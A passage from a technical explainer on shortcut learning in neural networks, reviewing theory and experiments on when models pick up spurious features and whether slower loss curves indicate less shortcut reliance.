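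They also tested this on neural networks, starting from a dataset in which the shortcut was right half the time. They then copied the examples where it was right until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Copying adds no new information and leaves the largest-margin solution unchanged. Networks trained on the copied data still relied more on the shortcut, both on handwritten digits and on photographs of objects. So how often a shortcut is right can have a lasting effect purely through the course of training.

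With more realistic data, the largest-margin solution itself may use the shortcut. A core feature such as the shape of a digit is spread over many inputs, and Nagarajan and colleagues found that a linear model needed larger weights to fit more digits by their shape. The model can keep its weights smaller, and so get a larger relative margin, by using the shortcut for the many aligned examples and fitting only the few conflicting ones by shape. The linear model of Puli and colleagues reached this kind of solution, using the shortcut where it worked and memorizing the other examples.

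A network can therefore learn a shortcut first on both kinds of dataset but later rely on it less on only one of them. The early part of the loss curve doesn't distinguish the two kinds.

### Fast and slow patterns in wide networks

A real network has far more than two weights, and they interact. The neural tangent kernel makes such networks easier to analyse. It measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. In an extremely wide network, the kernel hardly changes during training, so researchers can use it to calculate the whole course of training.

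The kernel has eigenfunctions, which are patterns of output across the examples that training corrects independently of one another. Each has an eigenvalue that sets how fast this happens. If the loss is the squared difference between output and label, the error in a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks as

error at time *t* = initial error × e<sup>−ηλ*t*</sup>

where η is the learning rate. Suppose one pattern has ten times the eigenvalue of another. By the time training has removed 99% of the error in the faster pattern, it has removed only 37% of the error in the slower one.

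The two-weight model has two such patterns, with eigenvalues of 9.67 and 0.34. The pattern with the larger eigenvalue is 0.27 times the core input plus 0.96 times the shortcut input, so it is mostly the shortcut. Training corrects it about 29 times as fast as the other pattern.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) derives the eigenvalues for linear networks on clustered data, such as water birds on water and water birds on land. A pattern has a larger eigenvalue if it points towards a cluster that contains more examples or lies further from the origin. In a dataset with a strong shortcut, the examples where the shortcut agrees with the label form the largest clusters, so the network first learns the patterns that point towards those clusters.

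These patterns also count for more after training has converged. When the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, the final weight on the direction of a cluster has the size

weight = *πr* / (*V* + *πr*²)

where *π* is the cluster's share of the examples, *r* is the distance of its centre from the origin, and *V* is the average variance within clusters, meaning how widely the examples scatter around their centres. Suppose there are two aligned clusters with 45% of the examples each and two conflicting clusters with 5% each, all at a distance of 1:

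| Variance within clusters | Weight, aligned cluster | Weight, conflicting cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.980 |

Putting weight on a direction also amplifies the random scatter of every example along it. With a lot of scatter, fitting a large cluster is worth the added noise, but fitting a small one is much less worthwhile. Cluster size stops mattering when there is almost no scatter, because the network can then fit all the clusters equally well.

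Lim and colleagues conclude that the pull towards large margins can't be the only cause of shortcut learning, because shortcut learning also occurs with squared loss and with a debiasing method that penalizes large outputs. As that penalty grows, the solution approaches the squared-loss solution, which still favours the large clusters.

The result only loosely links how fast a feature is learned early on to its final influence. A cluster further from the origin has a larger eigenvalue but can get a smaller final weight, which Lim and colleagues list as a limitation. Their "features" are also directions towards clusters of examples, so a single feature may combine the bird and the background.

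They checked the idea on ResNet-18, a standard image network, by measuring how closely a set of labels matched the kernel's fast patterns. On photographs of birds and of celebrities' faces, the shortcut labels matched better than the true ones. But they chose the shortcut labels by inspecting what the trained network predicted, so the labels were sure to resemble something the network had learned. In a cleaner check, the shortcut was a white patch in the corner of images of digits. Enlarging the patch from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels made the shortcut labels match the fast patterns more closely.

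### A core feature that needs two inputs at once

The two-weight model learns the shortcut first because the shortcut is larger. A shortcut can also be learned first because it is simpler, and Tyler LaBonte and Vidya Muthukumar prove a case of this in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each example consists of *d* inputs that are all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two inputs differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as XOR. The third input is the shortcut and matches the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining inputs are noise.

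Neither of the first two inputs carries any information about the label by itself, so a network has to combine them, while it can use the shortcut directly. The network in the proof has one hidden layer and sees new examples at every step. Training goes through three phases:

1. In a very short opening phase, each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as that unit's weight on the output, so that every unit pushes the prediction towards the label the shortcut indicates.
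2. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The weights for XOR grow too, but from a much smaller start. Part of their growth at each step is smaller by a factor of about √*d*, which is 100 for 10,000 inputs. By the end of this phase the network's predictions follow the shortcut almost entirely.
3. For most of training, the aligned examples have large margins and small gradients. The growth of the shortcut slows down, but the growth of the XOR weights is now exponentially suppressed.

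By the end of training, accuracy approaches 100% on aligned examples and 0% on conflicting ones as *d* grows. The same amount of training would have been enough for the network to learn XOR without the shortcut.

The proof requires λ to be much smaller than 1/ln *d*, so conflicting examples must become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. The proof uses this condition only for the last phase. If conflicting examples make up a fixed share of the data, the network still learns the shortcut first, but the shortcut may not stop it from learning the core feature. The shortcut's weights grow too large for the conflicting examples and start to shrink, which weakens the suppression. In simulations with 100 inputs and enough conflicting examples, several hidden units learned XOR around step 500, and the network eventually classified both kinds of example correctly, although other units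 kept the shortcut.

LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse a simplified version with a single hidden unit. Once the shortcut has settled, the core feature grows exponentially at the rate

2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ)

This gives 0.40 if 10% of the examples conflict, 0.091 if 1% do, and 0.014 if 0.1% do. The core feature always overtakes the shortcut eventually, but with few conflicting examples this can take longer than anyone trains a network. This part drops several terms from the full equations, so it supports the simulations but doesn't prove that a whole network behaves the same way.

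### Separate loss curves for aligned and conflicting examples

The idea of plotting the two losses separately comes from *Learning from Failure* by Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020). They coloured handwritten digits so that 99% of the training images of each digit had that digit's usual colour, and trained a network to recognise the digit. The loss on aligned images quickly fell to near zero. The loss on conflicting images rose at first and began to fall only once the aligned loss was near zero, as in the two-weight model.

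With only 1% of the examples in conflict, an increase of 1 in their loss adds just 0.01 to the average.

Nam and colleagues then swapped the roles of the two features, so that the network had to recognise the colour and the digit was the potential shortcut. They did the same with photographs of objects that had a particular kind of image corruption, such as blur or noise, for each type of object. They tested every network on images in which the two features were unrelated:

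| Feature to recognise | Potential shortcut | Accuracy after biased training | Accuracy after unbiased training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Colour | 50.3% | 96.4% |
| Colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100% |
| Object | Corruption | 22.7% | 80.0% |
| Corruption | Object | 98.3% | 99.6% |

The correlation was equally strong in both directions, but it did serious harm only when the potential shortcut was the easier feature. When it was the harder feature, the loss curves for aligned and conflicting images were nearly identical. The two-weight model behaves the same way if the shortcut input has size 1/3 instead of 3. Its loss initially falls at a rate of 0.27 on aligned examples and 0.23 on conflicting ones.

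These experiments cover artificial colours and corruptions, much like the artificial code that BERT picked up early in the work of Utama and colleagues. Arda Fazla and Abolfazl Hashemi used more natural-looking pictures in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*. They trained ResNet50, a larger image network, on the pictures of birds pasted onto land or water. Every few epochs, they showed the network the full picture, the bird alone and the background alone for land birds on land. They recorded the logits, the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities. The logits for the background alone levelled off much sooner than those for the bird alone.

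This measurement is better evidence of what the network used than a loss curve is, because it separates the bird from the background. But a bird cut out of its background looks unlike anything in the training set, which may also lower its score. The measurement covers only one aligned group, so it doesn't show how the network treated land birds on water.

### When a shortcut comes first

Fazla and Hashemi state a condition for very wide networks under which a shortcut comes first:

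β<sub>s</sub>(2α − 1) > β<sub>c</sub>

Here α is the share of aligned examples, and β<sub>s</sub> and β<sub>c</sub> are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature. If the condition holds, training starts with a period in which the expected loss is below ln 2 ≈ 0.693 on every aligned example and above it on every conflicting one. The shortcut has to be 1.11 times as strong as the core feature when 95% of the examples are aligned, and five times as strong when 60% are.

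The two-weight model has a condition of the same form if an input's strength is defined as the square of its size. The shortcut's strength is then 9 and the core feature's is 1. Since 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 is more than 1, the loss on conflicting examples rises at first. The condition is hard to apply to real data because no one knows the strengths in advance, and Fazla and Hashemi deliberately leave them undefined.

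*Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Early Training Dynamics* (Murali, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses prediction depth as a practical measure of difficulty. At each layer of a trained network, the researchers classified an example by the labels of the training examples with the most similar activations. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which this classification no longer changes. The average depth was 2.2 for handwritten digits, 3.9 for pictures of clothing and 6.8 for photographs of vehicles.

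They then joined two pictures, one above the other, so that both determined the label perfectly in training. The lower picture was the core feature. After training, they blanked out the upper picture and measured accuracy again:

| Upper picture (depth) | Lower picture (depth) | Accuracy with the upper picture blank |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 99.0% |
| Digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 50.8% |
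| Vehicles (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.3% |
| Digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 50.5% |
| Vehicles (6.8) | Digits (2.2) | 99.5% |
| Characters with a white patch (1.1) | Digits (2.2) | 68.8% |

Guessing between two labels gives 50% accuracy. The networks ignored the upper picture when it was harder than the lower one, and relied almost entirely on it in two of the three pairs where it was easier. The third pair is less clear because the networks still learned something about the digits on average, even though the patch was the easiest of all the features. Results for this pair also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The digits were also easy, so the gap in depth was only 1.1 layers.

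Murali and colleagues conclude that a spurious feature becomes a shortcut only if it is much easier to learn than the core feature. This is consistent with Hermann and Lampinen's finding that networks prefer easy features. When the difference in difficulty is small, a network can learn the spurious and core features together.

The same measure works on medical images, where the shortcut occurs in real data. A collapsed lung is hard to see on a chest X-ray, but many patients in a widely used dataset already had a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition. The network separated patients from healthy people much better when the patients had a drain, scoring 0.94 with one and 0.74 without, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. After the first epoch, some examples already had a very low prediction depth, and their number stayed nearly constant for the rest of training.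 Heat maps showed that the early layers responded to drains and other irrelevant objects.

A low depth only shows that the network predicted the label from an easy feature, which could be an obvious sign of the disease instead of a shortcut. Murali and colleagues treat a low depth as suspicious when experts find the task difficult. They also report that plots of accuracy during training did not reveal the shortcut.

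### Preferences that change during training

Even when a model clearly learns a shortcut first, the shortcut's lead over other features can be temporary. In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) derived exact equations for how a linear classifier with many inputs learns when it trains on new examples at every step. The examples form two clusters on opposite sides of the origin. The direction from one cluster to the other is the shortcut, and a different direction determines the label.

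The classifier aligns with the shortcut over a time of about 1/(η(*v* + Δ)) and with the core direction over a time of about 1/(ηΔ). Here *v* measures how far apart the clusters are, Δ is the variance within them, and time is the number of examples divided by the number of inputs. In one case, *v* is 16, Δ is 0.1 and η is 0.5, so the times are 0.12 and 20, and the classifier aligns with the shortcut about 160 times as fast. The shortcut classifies 90% of the examples correctly, and for a while the classifier follows it almost perfectly. Later the classifier moves away from the shortcut and aligns almost perfectly with the core direction. It never sees the same example twice, so it can't rely on memorizing the examples that conflict with the shortcut.

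Jain and colleagues also let the two clusters stand for groups of people with slightly different rules for the label, and followed the loss on each group. The group with the lower loss can change twice during training:

1. At first the classifier does better on the larger and less varied group, where the shortcut is most consistent.
2. It then does better on the group with the higher variance, because its examples have larger inputs and produce larger gradients.
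3. At the end it does better on the group with the larger product of its share of the data and its standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

In the paper's example, one group makes up 75% of the data and has a variance of 0.1, and the other makes up 25% and has a variance of 0.5. Multiplying each group's share by its standard deviation gives 0.24 and 0.18, so the larger group has the lower loss at the beginning and end, but not in between.

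They found similar reversals in small neural networks. In one experiment, the networks had to detect whether a digit was rotated. One group of digits made up only 10% of the data but had five times the contrast of the other group. The networks did better on the high-contrast digits than on the others early in training, but worse at the end.

Another experiment, on photographs of animals and vehicles, varied only the share of each group. The loss curves overlapped almost perfectly for most of training and separated only late. Networks with nearly identical early curves later favoured different groups.

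## What the loss on hard examples says about learned features

Zihao Li and colleagues attribute DBR's slower loss curve to its focus on hard examples, which take longer to fit. This supports their conclusion only if slow progress on hard examples means the model is learning the core feature instead of the shortcut. But progress may also be slow because the examples are mislabeled, or because a shortcut the model has already learned is hindering it from learning the core feature. If the loss on hard examples later falls, the model may only have memorized them. And some models learn the core feature only after fitting the aligned examples very quickly.

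### Mislabelled and ambiguous examples

*Dataset Cartography* (2020) sorts training examples by how a model's answers to them develop. After each epoch, one records the probability that the model gives to the label in the dataset. The mean and the standard deviation of these probabilities then place the example in one of three regions. Here are three invented examples:

| Probability of the given label, epochs 1 to 5 | Mean | Standard deviation | Region |
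|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | Easy to learn |
| 0.05, 0.04, 0.06, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | Hard to learn |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.40, 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.33 | Ambiguous |

In experiments on four datasets with a larger relative of BERT, the hard-to-learn examples were often data errors. Ambiguous examples helped the model reach high performance.

A conflicting example could fall into either of the last two regions. It looks ambiguous if the model gets it wrong at first by relying on the shortcut and later corrects the error by using the core feature. If the model never corrects the error, the example looks just like a mislabeled one.

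Methods that give more weight to hard examples can also give more weight to mislabelled ones. Suppose that 5% of a dataset is mislabelled, and that the shallow model of Utama and colleagues gives the recorded label a probability of 0.05 on those examples and 0.95 on all others. Their formula gives the mislabelled examples a weight of 0.95 and the rest a weight of 0.05, so the mislabelled 5% get half of the total weight. Training would be slow because of the wrong labels, not because the model was avoiding a shortcut.

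### Easy examples without a shortcut

Examples that a model learns easily don't always contain a shortcut. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, started from the idea that a very simple solution to a difficult problem is probably a shortcut. They took pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and added a shortcut to 30% of the training images in each class. In one version, the shortcut was a line of three pixels in the corner, red for one class and blue for the other; in another, it was a faint noise pattern. The other 70% were ordinary images, so no training image conflicted with the shortcut.

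They trained one network on these images and weighted each image by one minus the probability that this network gave to the right label, as Utama and colleagues had done. Then they trained a large network with those weights. The first network was either a tiny one with a single convolutional layer or another large one. To see whether the weights singled out the images with a shortcut, they fitted a simple classifier that saw only an image's weight:

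| Shortcut | Accuracy with weights from the tiny network | Accuracy with weights from the large network |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured line | 91.5% | 70.0% |
| Noise pattern | 90.4% | 70.0% |

Always answering "no shortcut" would also be right for 70% of the images, so the large network's weights revealed almost nothing about which images had a shortcut. The weights suppressed both kinds of image because the network could learn ordinary images too.

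With the tiny network's weights, the final network was about equally accurate on test images with a correct shortcut, a misleading one or none. The large network's weights also improved accuracy on images with a misleading shortcut, but by less, and they lowered accuracy on images with a correct shortcut or none.

Dagaev and colleagues trained their large networks for 150 epochs, so this result is about which images are easy for a large network by the end of training. Stopping early, as Utama and colleagues did, might separate the two kinds of image better. But even the tiny network's weights helped less when the two classes, such as frogs and ships, were easy to tell apart. This may be because the tiny network could then learn something about the objects themselves.

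They also suggest treating a small gap between a simple and a large network as a warning sign. On coloured digits, a simple linear classifier reached 97.0% and a large network 99.9%, and both did badly once the colours were removed. The gap was wider on digits without colours, at 90.8% against 99.6%. But 90.8% is still a high score for such a simple model on data with no added shortcut.

### How a learned shortcut slows the core feature

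As in the model with two weights, a learned shortcut can make the model learn the core feature more slowly. The loss on conflicting examples then stays high because the model relies on the shortcut, so slow progress would indicate more shortcut use. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied this with artificial data that let them set the difficulty of both features.

Each example is a list of inputs, each either +1 or −1. The core feature is a function of some of these inputs and always equals the label. The shortcut is a function of other inputs and equals the label in a share λ of the examples, the aligned ones. In the XOR proof, λ was instead the share of conflicting examples. The remaining inputs are noise.

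In one set of experiments, both functions were parities. A parity multiplies inputs that are each +1 or −1, so it is +1 if an even number of them are −1. Changing any one input flips the result, so a network learns nothing useful from only some of the inputs. Parities of many inputs are therefore much harder to learn than parities of a few.

Qiu and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden units on a continuous supply of new examples. They counted the epochs until its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature (97.5% accuracy) on data where the shortcut was uninformative. The network took longer when the shortcut was simpler and when it was more reliable. Even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature caused a delay. Reliability made little difference until the shortcut matched the core feature in about 80% of the examples, after which the delay grew sharply.

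With unlimited data, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when 99% of the examples were aligned. But many runs on a limited training set finished with a low correlation.

The delay starts with the order of learning. At the beginning of training, two more inputs in a parity weaken the gradient towards it by a factor of roughly *n*, the total number of inputs. A network therefore learns the parity with fewer inputs first, unless it is barely correlated with the label. One can then work out how much this weakens the signal for the core feature:

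1. A model that uses only the shortcut has its lowest loss when it gives a probability of λ to the label that the shortcut indicates. The right label then has a probability of λ on aligned examples and 1 − λ on conflicting ones.
2. With cross-entropy, the strength with which an example pulls on the model's output is one minus the probability of the right label. This is 1 − λ for an aligned example and λ for a conflicting one.
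3. The core feature is right on every example, so all examples pull towards it. The aligned ones contribute λ × (1 − λ) and the conflicting ones (1 − λ) × λ, which adds up to 2λ(1 − λ).
4. If the shortcut were uninformative, the model would start by giving every right label a probability of 0.5, and the total pull would be 0.5.

Dividing the two totals gives the factor by which the shortcut shrinks the core gradient:

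2λ(1 − λ) / 0.5 = 4λ(1 − λ)

The next table compares this factor with the losses of the shortcut-only model:

| Aligned examples | Core gradient, relative to no shortcut | Loss on conflicting examples | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 2.30 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 0.04 | 4.61 | 0.06 |

A more reliable shortcut gives the model a lower average loss and a weaker signal for learning anything else. When the shortcut agrees with the label in 99% of examples, the gradient towards the core feature is a twenty-fifth of its normal size, and the loss on the examples where they disagree stays near 4.61 for a long time. Someone who saw only that the model was slow to fit these hard examples might wrongly conclude that it was avoiding the shortcut.

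The calculation assumes that one part of the network has learned the shortcut as well as possible and that the rest still outputs almost nothing. It therefore describes when the core feature begins to emerge, and the slowdown weakens as the model becomes more confident in that feature. In the XOR theorem, the core signal is suppressed much more strongly because conflicting examples become vanishingly rare.

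The shortcut still makes the average loss fall faster at the very start of training. A model whose loss falls slowly from the beginning may not be using a shortcut, while one whose loss drops quickly and then stalls may be relying on one heavily.

A model may retain a shortcut even after its loss on conflicting examples falls. In these experiments, the hidden units divided into two groups, one responding mainly to the shortcut inputs and the other to the core inputs. When the shortcut was reliable, the shortcut units persisted after the network had learned the core feature. In the parity task, the final layer's average weight was 1.53 on core units and 0.97 on shortcut units. After Qiu and colleagues retrained only that layer on balanced data, the averages were 0.57 and 0.01, respectively. Without retraining, the network gradually lost the shortcut only when the shortcut was weak, with about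 60% of the examples aligned.

### Shortcuts learned together with the core feature

A network learns a parity late and rather suddenly, which makes the order of learning unusually clear. Qiu and colleagues also used staircase functions, which a network can learn step by step and which they consider closer to real data. With three inputs, one computes

*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub>

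and the function is +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. The first input alone gives the right answer 75% of the time, and each further term builds on the one before.

When both the shortcut and the core feature were staircases, the network learned parts of both at the same time, so there was no clear stage when it had learned only the shortcut. Several debiasing methods need such a stage to find the conflicting examples. *Just Train Twice* (2021) trains a standard model briefly, treats the examples it gets wrong as the conflicting group, and gives them more weight when training a second model. SPARE, proposed in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024), clusters the examples of each class by the network's early outputs, then trains again and samples more often from the smaller clusters.

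Qiu and colleagues tested how well these methods find the conflicting examples, using the Jaccard score. If *A* is the group that a method picks out and *B* the true conflicting group, then

Jaccard score = size of (*A* ∩ *B*) / size of (*A* ∪ *B*)

A perfect match scores 1. The harder staircase dataset had 60,000 examples, about 6,000 of them conflicting. A method that picked 6,000 examples, 4,000 of them correctly, would score 4,000/8,000 = 0.5.

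Both methods identified the conflicting group well when the shortcut was much simpler than the core feature, as in the parity task. Neither reached 0.5 at any stage of training on the harder staircase data, or on joined pictures where the network had to tell cats from dogs, with cars and trucks as the shortcut.

Giving extra weight to the wrong examples can weaken a model's correlation with the core feature. On the staircase data, that correlation was 0.56 after standard training, 0.76 after training without a shortcut, and between −0.31 and 0.28 after training with four debiasing methods. On the cat and dog pictures, it was about 0.38 after standard training and between −0.22 and 0.15 with the four methods.

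Yang and colleagues report much better results for SPARE. Their theory treats a wide network as almost linear at the very beginning of training. A shortcut's contribution to the output then grows in proportion to how many more examples of one class than of the other contain it, so the outputs for aligned and conflicting examples move apart. In their experiments, clustering after one or two epochs was enough. They measured accuracy on the worst-scoring group, meaning the combination of label and shortcut on which the model did worst:

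| Dataset | Standard training | Just Train Twice | SPARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 0.0% | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| Birds on land or water | 62.6% | 83.1% | 91.6% |
| Celebrity faces | 47.7% | 81.5% | 90.3% |
| Cars with two shortcuts | 28.4% | 55.8% | 76.9% |

These gains are compatible with the failures on staircases. Qiu and colleagues argue that the popular test datasets have unusually simple shortcuts, so methods of this kind should work on them. Yang and colleagues also chose the epoch for clustering using validation examples with known groups, although they didn't always need them. On a subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, they had no group labels. They inspected the clusters by eye and found that the network had come to associate green leaves with insects.

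The argument from loss curves grew out of language data like MultiNLI, which may be a harder case. Qiu and colleagues report that the methods identified conflicting examples poorly on all the real datasets they tested. They also point out that shortcuts in such language data are hard to separate from the core feature, since removing a negation can change what a sentence means.

### When a model learns an example, and what the example contains

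In *Sebra*, Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025) measured how closely the point in training when a model learns an example reflects the shortcuts in that example. The model had to tell city cars from country cars in pictures. Most city cars appeared against a city background next to an object such as a fire hydrant, and most country cars in the countryside next to an animal.

They ranked the pictures by the epoch in which the probability of the right label first passed a fixed threshold. If learning time reflected shortcuts, pictures with two helpful cues would come first and pictures with two misleading ones last. They compared this expected order with the actual one using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. For standard training, tau was only 0.12 on the car pictures and 0.14 on photographs of celebrities.

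Their own method, Sebra, changes the training that produces the ranking. It removes each picture as soon as the model has learned it and gives more weight to the easier pictures among those that remain. This raised tau to 0.85 on the cars and 0.69 on the celebrities. Removing learned pictures without the extra weighting gave 0.79 on the cars.

Ease of learning carries information about shortcuts, but standard training obscures it. On the car pictures, the model learned the background first. Its accuracy at recognising the car and the accompanying object then rose together, much as with two staircases. Kappiyath and colleagues suggest that the easiest cue interferes with learning the others, and cite the slowdown found by Qiu and colleagues.

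They then used the ranking to train a less biased model, by teaching it to represent examples of the same class similarly even when their shortcuts differed. Accuracy on the worst-scoring group rose from 33.2% to 73.8% on the cars, from 36.0% to 65.3% on the celebrities, and from 66.8% to 72.3% on MultiNLI. These figures can't be compared directly with those for SPARE, because the two papers report different results even for the same method. *Just Train Twice* scores 33.3% on the cars in this paper and 55.8% in the other.

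The gains are a good reason to use early training to look for suspicious examples, but they give much weaker support for inferring shortcut use from an ordinary loss curve, because that curve comes from the kind of training that gave a tau of 0.12.

### Zero loss through memorization

If the loss on the conflicting training examples falls to zero, the model may have learned the core feature, but it may also have memorized the examples, as the linear model of Puli and colleagues did. Each of their examples had 300 inputs. One equalled the label, another was a shortcut ten times as large, and the other 298 were random noise.

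The model reached 100% accuracy on the training set. On test data where the shortcut matched the label 10% of the time instead of 90%, its accuracy was below 40% even after 50,000 epochs.

The model can memorize individual examples because the noise differs in each one. To memorize one conflicting example, it can multiply that example's noise values by its label and add a small fraction *g* of the result to the weights. This raises the example's own margin by about 298*g*. For any other example, the random products mostly cancel out, so the margin typically changes by only about 17*g* (17 is roughly the square root of 298). With more noise inputs, memorizing one example changes the other margins less.

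Puli and colleagues proved that combining the shortcut with memorization can require smaller weights than relying mainly on the core feature. When it does, gradient descent moves towards the combination. The proof requires a large shortcut, many noise inputs and relatively few conflicting examples. This can happen even in a model with fewer weights than examples, since theirs had 300 weights for 1,000 examples. They saw the same reliance on shortcuts in neural networks.

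Since both training losses approached zero, one would need separate curves for groups held out from training to see the problem.

Puli and colleagues also looked for a training method that avoids this solution. They proved that if a linear classifier has fewer inputs than training examples and gives every example exactly the same margin, it must use only the core feature. A shortcut raises some margins and lowers others, and the noise inputs can't cancel these differences across so many examples. They therefore designed loss functions that reward a larger margin only up to a threshold and penalize it beyond that. These loss functions reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks.

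Such a model never becomes extremely confident, so its cross-entropy can't approach zero. In this case, a higher final loss goes with less reliance on the shortcut. But any limit on confidence would keep the loss up, even on data without a shortcut.

### Fast saturation before the core feature

A model can fit the aligned examples quickly and still learn the core feature. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) found that some small networks learned the core feature more often when the shortcut was more reliable. The task was to classify the sum of five whole numbers from 0 to 19 as odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest of the five was odd or even.

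They trained transformers, the type of network to which BERT belongs, with one or two layers. Each layer had one or two attention heads, the components that combine information from different positions in the input. They trained every design 30 times from different random starting points, for 15,000 epochs. A run counted as a success if it solved all 2,048 test sequences, in every one of which the shortcut gave the wrong answer. These are the numbers of successful runs out of 30:

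| Model | 50% aligned | 70% aligned | 90% aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| One layer, two heads | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Two layers, one head | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0 | 13 | 23 |

At 50% the shortcut is useless, which is what many debiasing methods try to achieve, but the two-layer models did worst at this setting.

When 90% of the examples were aligned, all the designs at first reached almost 100% accuracy on aligned examples and stayed close to zero on conflicting ones. In the successful runs, accuracy on conflicting examples began to rise after anywhere from a few hundred to more than 10,000 epochs. The early curves therefore showed that the models had learned the shortcut, but not which models would later overcome it.

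Chou and Hoang attribute the successes to saturation. Once the model is confident on the aligned examples, their gradients almost vanish. The conflicting examples still produce large gradients, which can reorganize a network that has enough capacity. In the two-layer, two-head models trained with 90% aligned examples, the gradient from conflicting examples at the end of training was on average 16.8 times as large as the gradient from aligned ones. With 50% aligned examples, the two gradients were about equal.

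This is consistent with the slowdown that Qiu and colleagues derived. A shortcut increases the relative influence of conflicting examples but weakens the total signal for the core feature, and both effects follow from the same calculation. If 90% of the examples are aligned and the model uses only the shortcut, each conflicting example pulls it towards the core feature with a strength of 0.9, and each aligned example with a strength of 0.1. There are nine times as many aligned examples, so the two groups pull equally hard in total, but their combined pull is only 36% of what it would be without the shortcut.

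A high ratio isn't enough for success, either. The smallest models had a ratio of 8.8 with 90% aligned examples, and none of them succeeded. The higher ratio in the two-layer models may be partly a result of success, since it was measured at the end of training, when most of them had already solved the task. Chou and Hoang suspect that the reorganization further reduces the gradient from aligned examples. They describe their evidence as correlational and leave direct interventions to future work. One such intervention would be to shrink the aligned examples' gradients without changing the data and see whether more runs succeed.

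Another possible explanation is that the shortcut is part of the solution in this task. A model that has learned whether the largest number is odd or even has learned something it needs for the sum, whereas in the data of Qiu and colleagues the two features used separate inputs. With balanced data, no single number helps predict the label, so the model must learn the whole rule at once.

One measurement fits this explanation. Chou and Hoang scored how well the attention heads' output distinguished odd from even numbers, out of a maximum of 0.867. In the two-layer, two-head models, when the shortcut was at its strongest, the score was already 0.80 with 90% aligned examples but only 0.29 with 50%. If this explains the successes, they may not carry over to shortcuts that contribute little or nothing to the intended solution, such as a background or a negation word.

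The results also varied between tasks. In one variant, the label was the remainder after dividing the sum by three, and the shortcut was the first number's remainder. When the shortcut matched the label in a third of the examples, which makes it uninformative, none of the two-layer, two-head runs succeeded. When it matched in 15%, 28 of 30 runs succeeded, and at 50%, 27 did. But with the largest number as the shortcut, the best one-layer design succeeded in 15 runs and the best two-layer design in only 8. When the original task used smaller numbers, from 0 to 10, the two-layer, two-head models succeeded in all 10 runs even with balanced data.

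Chou and Hoang checked accuracy every 100 epochs and counted a run as a success if it scored perfectly on the conflicting tests even once. They repeated the main experiment with stronger weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training. With 90% aligned examples, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head runs succeeded, but 15 of those later fell back to relying almost entirely on the shortcut.

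## Other reasons a loss curve falls more slowly

A slower loss curve is evidence of less shortcut use only if the two runs are comparable and nothing else explains the gap between them. This is hard to ensure with debiasing methods, because they reweight examples, soften labels, add penalties, hide words or change the batch size. Each of these changes can slow the fall in loss by itself, and some can do so while the model relies on the shortcut as much as before.

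### Smaller steps along the same path

Multiplying the loss by 0.1 shrinks every gradient to a tenth of its size, which has the same effect on each step as dividing the learning rate by ten. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that multiplying the loss by a constant and dividing the learning rate by the same constant gives exactly the same sequence of weights.

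With very small steps, training follows a continuous path,

d*w*/d*t* = −*c*η∇*L*(*w*)

where *w* stands for the weights, *t* for the number of steps, η for the learning rate, ∇*L* for the gradient of the loss and *c* for the constant. The constant sets how fast the weights move but not where they go. A slowed-down model passes through the same weights in the same order, so at any given loss it relies on the shortcut exactly as much as the faster model did.

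In the two-weight model, where the shortcut input is larger than the core input but right for only 90% of the examples, removing the shortcut changes the initial slope of the average loss from −1.69 to −0.25. A learning rate 6.76 times smaller does the same:

| Examples | With the shortcut | With the shortcut, smaller learning rate | Without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | −2.05 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
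| Conflicting | +1.55 | +0.23 | −0.25 |
| Average | −1.69 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The two slow runs have the same average slope at the start, but in one of them the loss on conflicting examples is rising. Later their averages separate too, and the slowed-down model, which uses the shortcut, has the slower curve, the opposite of what the argument would suggest. If the normal learning rate is 0.01, its average loss at step 676 is still 0.29, with a loss of 1.43 on conflicting examples, while the model without the shortcut has an average loss of 0.15.

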